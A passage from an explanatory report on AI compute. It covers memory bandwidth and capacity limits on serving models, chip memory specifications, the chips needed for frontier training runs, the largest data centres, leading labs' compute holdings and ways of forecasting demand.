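Communication between GPUs probably accounts for part of the lost bandwidth. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens must travel to the GPUs that hold their assigned experts. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that this traffic can take 47% of the time for a pass through the model, even over fast links. The researchers work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links and benefits if buyers see communication as the bottleneck, but the figure is compatible with Epoch AI's fit.

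The two efficiencies are unequal, so memory reads slow down more than arithmetic. For 8,000-token inputs, arithmetic time per user rises from 1.17 to 1.79 ms, while cache-reading time rises from 0.52 to 1.73 ms and weight-reading time rises to 2.9 seconds. Arithmetic would then become the limit only at around 44,000 users, more than the rack's memory can hold. Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 tokens per second therefore depends on speculative decoding, which its model includes and which reduces memory reads.

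SemiAnalysis' benchmarks offer a rough test of the rule, because GB200 and GB300 racks have the same bandwidth, but the GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster and has more memory. On agentic work with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, SemiAnalysis measured 5,081 tokens per second per GPU on the GB200 and 4,925 on the GB300 when each user received 240 tokens per second. At 187 tokens per second per user, the GB200 was 16% ahead. The GB300's faster arithmetic brought no gain at these speeds, as expected if data movement limits performance. The GB200's lead presumably reflects software settings, so small differences in such benchmarks mean little.

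### How many users fit in memory

Memory capacity separately limits how many users a rack can serve at once. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory, which leaves 12.9 TB for caches after the weights are loaded. A GB300 rack has 20.2 TB left. If the rack needs no other working space, the number of users who fit is the remaining memory divided by the size of one user's cache at the end of an answer.

| Tokens per user | Cache size | Users per GB200 rack | Users per GB300 rack |
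|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.32 GB | 40,800 | 63,900 |
| 26,000 | 0.91 GB | 14,100 | 22,100 |
| 129,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,850 | 4,460 |
| 262,000 (the model's maximum) | 9.2 GB | 1,400 | 2,190 |

Short requests leave most of this memory empty. Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second, so a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second can serve about 11,400 users. That is little more than a quarter of the number whose requests would fit in memory.

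Agents use memory quite differently from single-turn requests. A coding agent takes many turns, and most of its input at each turn is text it has already processed, so an operator who keeps the cache avoids most of the prefill. Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn that starts with nothing cached. AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays multi-turn sessions, including the pauses between turns and the reuse of the cache, as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes.

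If an agent has 128,000 tokens of input and 90% of them are already in the cache, prefill arithmetic drops from 57 ms to about 10 ms. After the correction for real performance, all the arithmetic takes 20 ms per user, compared with 92 ms without reuse. Reading the cache takes 26 ms, so bandwidth becomes the limit. Epoch AI's estimates for long inputs therefore understate both total output and how much agents depend on memory.

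Memory capacity can also run out, because an agent's cache must be kept while the agent waits for a test to run or a web page to load. Without speculative decoding, the rack in this example could generate 35 tokens per second for each of about 800 agents at once, and it has room for 2,850 caches. If agents spend more than about 70% of their time waiting, the memory fills up before the rack reaches 800 active agents. Operators then move idle caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, a step SemiAnalysis describes as necessary for long conversations. This cheaper memory is slower, so operators have to move the caches back efficiently when the agents resume.

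### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI scaled its result up to the roughly 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025. At 72 GPUs per rack, they would fill 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the output the unrounded formulas give at 65% arithmetic efficiency, assuming bandwidth doesn't limit output.

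| Input length | Epoch AI's estimate, output tokens per second | Arithmetic limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 30 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |

The calculations agree well for long inputs, where prefill arithmetic dominates, and less well for short ones. For inputs of 8,000 tokens, GB200 racks contribute 10.8 billion of Epoch AI's total of 20 billion tokens per second (27,000 racks at 400,000 tokens per second each). Capacity differs 40-fold between short and long inputs, far more than any rounding error, so a forecast of token capacity means little unless it gives the input length.

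These "world" figures cover about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so including older Nvidia chips, TPUs and other chips would raise them. But developers use many of the chips for training, and the leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed from prices and assumed profit margins that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Epoch AI also expected capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would give 1.7 to 68 billion tokens per second by the end of 2026. Whether that is enough depends on demand for tokens, which is harder to estimate.

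In October 2026 Epoch AI published a different kind of estimate, based on memory supply. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) takes projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027, calculates how many GB300-equivalent GPUs they could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each GPU can run. It estimates that agents based on the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so this equals roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, at least 10 times as many. The estimate counts hardware from the date of production, but data centres may take time to install it.

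### Memory by chip type

The next table lists the memory capacity and bandwidth that manufacturers have published for their main chips. The last column divides capacity by bandwidth to give the time a chip needs to read its whole memory once. When the memory is full, each decode step takes at least this long.

| Chip | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
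| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 29 ms |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 36 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (plan of March 2025) | about 1,000 GB | about 32 TB/s | 31 ms |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 20 ms |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 26 ms |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | 33 ms |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 29 ms |
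| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 36 ms |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 36 ms |
| AMD MI455X (as announced) | 432 GB | 19.6 TB/s | 22 ms |

Rubin has no more memory than the B300 but reads it almost three times as fast. A rack of 72 Rubin chips would read Kimi K2.6's weights in 0.32 ms, compared with 0.87 ms for 72 B300s. It would generate text much faster for the same users but have no more room for idle agents' caches. AMD has generally offered more memory capacity than Nvidia's chips of the same period, and the MI455X has 50% more than Rubin.

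Amazon has said Trainium4 will have four times the bandwidth of Trainium3, or about 20 TB per second. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that average memory per custom accelerator will grow almost fivefold between 2024 and 2028. These figures are less certain than those for chips already on sale, especially while a memory shortage gives designers a reason to fit less.

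### Growth in bandwidth and in inference capacity

According to Epoch AI, all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, a total that has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Across some 20 million chips, the average is 3.5 TB per second, close to the bandwidth of an H100.

Epoch AI estimated total memory bandwidth by multiplying each chip's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia's accounts do not separate the H100 from the H200. Relying mainly on TrendForce reports, Epoch AI modelled the H200's share of sales as rising from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. An error in this share would have little effect on the total. Four million H100s would have a combined bandwidth of 13 million TB per second, and the same number of chips split equally between H100s and H200s would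 have 16 million. The published 90% range for the overall total is 68 to 75 million TB per second.

Epoch AI's May article compares 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth with 3.4-fold growth in computing power, which probably gives a misleading impression that bandwidth is growing faster. The bandwidth figure appears to describe the running total, while Epoch AI's similar figure of 3.3 for computing power comes from quarterly additions. The running total of computing power also grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025. Bandwidth has no clear lead in individual chips either. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and 8-bit speed 2.5-fold.

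Li found in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power came to support about 1.8 times as much agentic work. Faster memory can't explain most of this gain, since a B200 has slightly less bandwidth per unit of 8-bit speed than an H100 and a third less than an H200. The more likely cause is the move from servers with eight GPUs to racks with 72. Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic may also have helped.

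If so, some of the gain will happen only once. Once most of the world's chips are in large racks, inference capacity should grow more nearly in line with computing power and bandwidth, unless another generation brings a similar jump. Nvidia advertises such a jump, saying a Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on agentic coding with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. Rubin's bandwidth is less than three times the B300's, so the figure probably depends on comparing the racks at a speed the older one can barely reach. At lower speeds, Rubin's advantage is probably much smaller.

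### What lowers the need for memory

Model designers have reduced memory needs most by shrinking the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short compressed list per token instead of separate keys and values for all 64 heads. The list takes 35 KB per token at 8 bits, while full keys and values would take about 1 MB, 28 times as much. A GB200 rack that fits 40,800 users with 9,000 tokens each would fit only about 1,400 if it stored full keys and values. Attention in decode takes three to four times as many operations with the compressed list, but that is usually a good trade when bandwidth is the limit.

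Newer models also keep a growing cache in fewer layers. The other layers use linear attention, which condenses all earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Solar Open 2, a Korean model, has three linear-attention layers for every ordinary one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts its memory and computing needs for a million tokens at about a quarter of those of a design with only ordinary layers. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, keeps a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that its cache for a million tokens takes up 22.9 GiB (24.6 GB) at 16 bits, about a thirteenth of what Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B needs. When both use 8-bit precision, Kimi K3 stores about a third as much per token as Kimi K2.6.

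Lower precision shrinks both weights and caches. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 would fill 2 TB instead of 500 GB, and each reading of the weights would take 3.5 ms. Fewer bits also speed up arithmetic on chips that support the format. Nvidia distributes a version of the model, *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), in its own 4-bit format. But developers have already taken most of this gain by going from 16 bits to 4, and halving again to 2 bits would leave only four possible values for each stored number.

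Speculative decoding reduces the number of times a chip reads the weights and caches. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have generated. Each correct guess saves a full reading. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode output at a given batch size but raise total output only 1.6- to 2-fold, because prefill doesn't get faster. Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity to save bandwidth, so it stops helping once arithmetic is the limit.

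Operators can also run prefill and decode on separate chips, each suited to its stage. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis allows this, cache reuse and speculative decoding in its test of agentic work, on the grounds that real services use all three. Forecasts that leave out these methods will overstate the number of chips a workload needs.

They will not necessarily overstate total demand for memory, because developers have used much of the saving to build larger models that read longer texts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 TB at 4 bits. A GB200 rack takes 2.4 ms to read them, nearly three times as long as for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3 also accepts a million tokens, about four times as many as Kimi K2.6. With the cache at 16 bits, the rack has room for fewer than 500 users at that length, compared with 1,400 for Kimi K2.6 at its maximum length.

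## How many chips frontier training takes

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write, but the number of chips in a training run depends mostly on arithmetic:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

Training a model takes about six operations per active weight for every token of training text. Two produce a prediction, as in prefill, and four calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with a trillion active weights would therefore need about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on 83 trillion tokens.

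An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip completes 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so 57,000 would be enough. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so the same run would need 220,000. A run ten times as large, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would need 1.45 million H100s or 570,000 GB200s.

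Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives realistic ranges for these inputs. Past runs achieved utilisation between 20% and 60%, and recent frontier runs lasted about 100 days. Epoch AI expects developers to limit runs to about nine months, because beyond that they would gain more by waiting for better hardware. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

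| Change from the first example | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| None | 145,000 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 289,000 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 96,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 73,000 |
| 60 days instead of 100 | 241,000 |
| Nine months instead of 100 days | 54,000 |
| One more year of growth in training FLOP, at 4.6-fold a year | 666,000 |

Speed and utilisation have to refer to the same number format. An H100 running at 50% of its 16-bit speed does the same work per second as one running at 25% of its 8-bit speed. A forecaster who combines the 8-bit speed with a utilisation measured in 16-bit will estimate half as many chips as are needed.

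The formula can also estimate a run's total compute from its chip count and duration. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dylan Patel* (2026) that Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts (MW) for about two months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts for computing equipment per H100, 2,090 per GB200 and 871 per Trainium2, so 200 MW could run 138,000 H100s, 96,000 GB200s or 230,000 Trainium2s. At 40% utilisation for 60 days, these would do 3 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and up to twice that in 8-bit. If Dylan Patel's figures are right, the first example is about the size of a recent frontier pretraining run.

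### Memory and the division of work

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) relies on

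A trillion weights then fill 16 terabytes (TB), 32 times as much as the 500 GB they take up at 4 bits each. That is the memory capacity of 200 H100s, 84 B200s or 56 B300s. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 560 H100s. These chip counts are far below 145,000, so computing time determines how many chips a run needs.

Memory determines how developers divide the work among the chips. They spread each copy of the model over a group of chips and train many groups at once on different text. After every step, the groups combine their gradients so that all copies stay identical. With 200 H100s per group, 145,000 chips would hold about 720 copies. Developers can make the groups smaller by splitting the optimiser's 12 bytes per weight across all the groups instead of duplicating them. Each copy then needs 4 TB, or 50 H100s.

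Chips also need memory for activations, the intermediate results of each prediction, which they reuse to calculate the gradients. If the activations don't fit, the chips can discard and recompute them, so a shortage of memory can indirectly increase the number of chips needed. Recomputing activations for the whole model adds two operations to the usual six. If the chips are just as busy as before, useful utilisation drops from 40% to 30% and the run needs 193,000 H100s instead of 145,000.

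### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does, because the model has to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Suppose the model generates each token once and trains on it once. Per token, generation takes two operations per active weight and training takes six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. On the previous section's figures for Kimi K2.6, corrected for real performance and without speculative decoding, a GB200 rack generating for 1,000 users at once reaches about 6% of its peak arithmetic speed. If training runs at 40% of peak, generation takes 69% of the total time, and the job needs 2.4 times as many chips as it would if generation also ran at 40%. Doubling the chips' memory bandwidth would cut the total time by about a third, compared with about a sixth for doubling their arithmetic speed.

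Developers publish little about how they split their runs between generation and training, so this is only an illustration. Larger batches and speculative decoding make generation more efficient. At 15% utilisation, generation would take a little under half the time. But developers who discard many attempts without training on them spend more of their time on generation.

Patel expects this kind of work to grow. He told Dwarkesh that the leading labs will use most of their computing power for "forward passes for training", which means running the model to produce training material, rather than for serving customers. If so, a forecast that applies 40% utilisation to all training will underestimate the number of chips needed, and demand for memory bandwidth will grow even if sales to customers don't.

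### The largest systems, forecast and built

Another way to forecast training hardware is to extrapolate from the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. Each system stood on one campus, contained AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The researchers estimate that their data covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

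The researchers fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. The number of chips per system grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold. The performance of company-owned systems grew faster, at 3.0-fold a year when measured in each chip's fastest number format. Training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in training FLOP that earlier research had found.

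Pilz and colleagues started their projection from xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Growth of 1.6-fold a year for five years gives 2.1 million, which they rounded to 2 million for June 2030. They calculated that this would be between 1% and 27% of that year's chip output. The range is wide because they combined two estimates of current output, 2 million and 4.5 million chips a year, with growth from 1.3- to 2-fold a year. The 27% figure now looks too high, since Nvidia alone sold about 4 million chips in 2024. Starting from 4 million, even the slowest growth would put the share at 13%.

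By late 2026 the largest sites were well ahead of the projection. The table compares the projection with SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis and Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. The estimates of computing and electrical power come from Epoch AI.

| | Projected for June 2026 | Projected for June 2027 | Colossus 2, late 2026 | New Carlisle, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
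| Chips | 300,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | about 1.25 million |
| Computing power | 0.5m H100e | 1m H100e | 1.48m H100e | 0.82m H100e |
| Electrical power | 600 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW |

The projection's growth rate implies about 750,000 H100e by late November, so Colossus 2 has about twice the projected computing power and is nine months ahead of the projection. The gap in electrical power is larger than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues included cooling, while Epoch AI's figures here cover only computing equipment.

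State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, based on a September post by Elon Musk. That many chips would draw about 1,200 MW, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed the site at 946 MW in early November. Either Musk counted chips that were not yet running or Epoch AI's estimate was out of date. In June, Epoch AI had checked an earlier phase against the site's cooling equipment and power generation, which were enough for roughly 850 to 900 MW.

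New Carlisle has 55% of Colossus 2's computing power but more than twice as many chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site uses Trainium2, so its 818,000 H100e would be about 1.25 million chips. Pilz and colleagues did not expect a system with that many chips until about 2029. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 1.75 million H100e in early 2028. Even if the added chips are twice as powerful as Trainium2, the site would then have close to 2 million chips, two years earlier than Pilz and colleagues projected for a system of that size.

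The projection may continue to trail the largest sites in computing power by about as much as it does now. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, although errors in the data could put the true rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. It expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Sites of about 3.5 million H100e in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion would then take the record by early 2028. The projection doesn't reach 3 million until June 2028, but construction delays could easily erase the sites' lead over it.

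Electrical power is the most doubtful part of the 2030 projection. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading system would need 9,000 MW, but the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking is due to reach about 2,260 MW in 2028. Pilz's team expected power to be the main constraint, so they thought developers would spread training runs over several sites.

### One run and a whole laboratory

A large site can work on more than one model. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025) that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems have consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest known run.

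Labs use most of the difference for research and serving customers. Patel estimates that about 50% of a leading lab's computing power goes to research, 10% to developing the models it releases and 40% to inference. Researchers test new designs, data mixtures and training settings, mostly in smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

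On Patel's split, the final run uses about a tenth of a lab's chips, so a lab whose final run occupies 145,000 H100s would have about 1.45 million H100e in total. That is fairly close to OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million at the end of 2025, of which about 900,000 went to research and training. The ratio is a rough guide, because final runs take up only part of the year and labs differ.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and assume that runs will grow to fill the sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* suggested in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. Mythos used at most about 240,000 H100e, even if all its chips were GB200s, so runs would have to grow tenfold by late 2027 to reach that level. Patel says labs have not trained on all their chips because sites are hard to link, large clusters are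 hard to coordinate, and generating more attempts in reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a better model. He expects automated research to shift more computing power towards training.

### What the leading labs hold

Epoch AI published estimates for five labs in September 2026. They cover computing power that the labs use, whether or not they own it.

| Lab | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% range |
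|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25–2.19m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01–2.55m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84–1.72m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61–1.64m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55–0.70m |

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1,900 MW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1,400 MW. OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI gave this figure a wider margin of error. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI first estimated the whole company's chips and then assumed that the AI lab used about half. Epoch AI admits that this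 involves a lot of guesswork.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's operating stock was about 16 million H100e if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million, or 22% to 30% of that stock. Epoch AI concluded in May that all five labs combined probably had less than half. Its September estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the stock with the shorter delay and 51% with the longer one. The shorter delay seems more likely, since the cloud company CoreWeave said its installation time had dropped from about three months to weeks during 2025.

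### How long the headroom lasts

Because the labs use only part of the world's computing power, they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calls the remainder headroom and warns that OpenAI and Anthropic could use it up within a few years. Its calculation is simple:

share after t years = starting share × (lab growth ÷ world growth)^t

Epoch AI starts the two labs at 20% of the world's operating computing power and assumes that their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five.

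The labs would run into difficulty before they reached 100%, because they would need nearly all the new chips first:

share of new chips = share at the start of the year × (lab growth − 1) ÷ (world growth − 1)

With Epoch AI's numbers, the two labs would take 30% of additions in 2026, 40% in 2027, 53% in 2028, 71% in 2029 and 95% in 2030. In 2031 they would need more chips than the world produced. The next table shows results under different assumptions.

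| Starting share | Lab growth per year | World growth per year | Share at end of 2028 | First year they need more than all new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 47% | 2031 |
| 15% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 36% | 2032 |
| 24% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 57% | 2030 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 73% | 2029 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 2.6 | 31% | 2036 |

The date when the headroom runs out depends least on the starting share and much more on the growth rates. The September estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at 2.9 million H100e, which is 15% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, or 24% of those running by then, allowing for a two-quarter delay. Switching between these shares moves the date by only two years. Epoch AI's latest one-year figure for world growth is 2.6-fold, down from the threefold growth it assumed in May, which alone brings the date forward from 2031 to 2029. If the labs also slowed to threefold growth, the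 headroom would last into the mid-2030s.

Fourfold growth was a cautious assumption for 2025, when the two labs' combined computing power grew almost fivefold on Epoch AI's estimates. It looks about right for 2026, because outside forecasts gave each lab 5,000 to 6,000 MW by the end of the year, about three times as much as before, and newer chips do more per watt. It may be too high for 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast was "low double-digit" gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) by the end of that year, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 GW would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in electrical power. With energy efficiency improving by about a third a year, as Pilz and colleagues found, computing power would grow about 3.4-fold.

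Patel's forecast is close to Epoch AI's calculation at first and then rises faster. He told Dwarkesh in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027, based partly on signed contracts. Patel and Dwarkesh also discussed whether the two labs could reach a combined 100 GW in 2028, which Patel thought would take 70–80% of that year's additions. By his own figures, it would take at least 90%, because the labs would have roughly 35 GW at the end of 2027 and need about 65 GW more, while he expects the whole world to add about 70 GW in 2028.

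Patel doubts that the labs could buy that much at close to current prices. Computing power costs roughly $10–15 million per megawatt per year, and he thinks the labs would have to pay $25–50 million to outbid everyone else. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it could afford some of this increase. But earning that much depends on selling the best model, and both labs have held back models for safety reasons. Google, Meta and Amazon may also prefer to keep their chips.

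The labs can take over old chips as well as new ones. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this could extend fourfold growth a little beyond the dates in the table, though each deal leaves fewer chips for later ones.

Once the headroom is gone, the labs can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI says that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year. But given its assumption that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to triple annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers such spending growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

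Training runs could keep growing for a while even then. If a final run takes 10% of a lab's computing power, the lab could triple that share and still have 70% left for research and customers.

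## Forecasting demand from usage and from spending

A forecaster who knows the size of a training run can calculate how many chips it needs. Demand from people using the finished models is harder to estimate. Forecasters can count the tokens people process and work out how many chips could serve them, or start from the money buyers plan to spend and work out what it buys. In 2026 the first approach gave growth of about tenfold a year in tokens, while the second gave growth of a little over twofold a year in the computing power added annually.

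### From tokens to chips

The usage method comes down to one division:

chips = output tokens per second ÷ output tokens per second per chip

A GB200 rack serving short requests to Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens per second, or 5,600 per GPU. Global demand for tokens is much less certain, and Epoch AI used three rough indicators of it in May 2026.

Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. Many of those tokens were probably for summaries in Search. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

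The third indicator extrapolates from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If they sent 25 input tokens for every output token, each employee generated about a million output tokens per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers, about 14 million people, generated output tokens at these rates, they would produce between 200 million and 4 billion per second.

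The top of that range looks too high. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 per working day, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue was roughly $70 billion in spring 2026. Apple's figure is also a limit for some staff, not an average. The bottom of the range is more plausible because it would cost about $60 billion a year at Kimi K2.6's prices.

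The other two figures have a different problem. They very probably count input and output tokens together. Epoch AI adjusted Google's figure for this, cutting it to about 130 million output tokens per second. But it seems to have compared Exponential View's unadjusted total with its own estimates of world capacity, which count only output tokens. The next table converts that total to output tokens before comparing it with capacity. Capacity is Epoch AI's estimate for the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, if they all ran Kimi K2.6.

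| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Share of capacity | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 560 million | 3% | 100,000 |
| 25,000 | 195 million | 3% | 110,000 |
| 128,000 | 39 million | 8% | 270,000 |

The correction greatly changes the estimated date of any shortage. Comparing 5 billion tokens directly with the medium-length capacity of 6 billion suggests that 85% of capacity is already in use. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would then pass capacity in about two months. Starting from 3%, it would take more than three years.

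However, the corrected numbers of GPUs are clearly too low. Even 270,000 of these GPUs have only as much computing power as about 700,000 H100s, and OpenAI alone had more than that for serving users at the end of 2025. One reason is that leading models are larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guessed that half of that price is profit and that Kimi K2.6 sells at cost, in which case GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much hardware to serve. Providers also need enough chips for the busiest hours of the day, and many of their chips are older Hopper GPUs, which handle far fewer tokens for the same arithmetic speed.

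Usage figures are therefore a poor guide to how many chips the world needs today. Forecasters mostly use them to estimate growth, where constant errors cancel out.

### What tenfold growth in tokens means

Epoch AI takes the tenfold growth as a sign that demand is rising much faster than supply, even for a model of fixed size at a fixed price. But Exponential View and Google count tokens that chips have already processed, so the count can't outgrow what chips can do. If tokens grew tenfold while computing power grew about threefold, providers must have used about a third as much computing per token or moved chips to inference from other work.

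Cheaper tokens have opposing effects on demand for chips. A smaller or better-designed model does the same job with less hardware, but the lower price also makes new uses worthwhile. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when the new uses outweigh the saving. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied the term to AI in April because total spending kept rising while the cost of computing fell.

Paid token use for large models rose 79% in November 2026, but the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore rose only 8%, compared with 40% in October. If the computing needed per token fell as much as the price, the extra tokens required only about 9% more chips. The computing needed per token may have fallen less, because providers were also competing on price. EconoTimes weights its average by volume,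 so the average also drops when customers move to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts a price.

Some of the fastest growth doesn't appear in paid usage, so a count of customers' tokens can miss a large part of what labs need. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers would pay, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This can't last long, because a year of monthly doubling would be a 4,000-fold increase.

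Small errors in growth rates also compound quickly. Tenfold growth a year is 21% a month. At 18% a month, use would grow 53-fold in two years, and at 24% it would grow 175-fold. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao, said in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) that forecasts a year or two ahead cover an extremely wide range of results. Anthropic sees its own usage every day, so an outside forecaster is unlikely to do better.

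### From spending to computing power

Spending is easier to measure than tokens, because listed companies have to report it. The growth calculation multiplies two factors:

growth in computing power added = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

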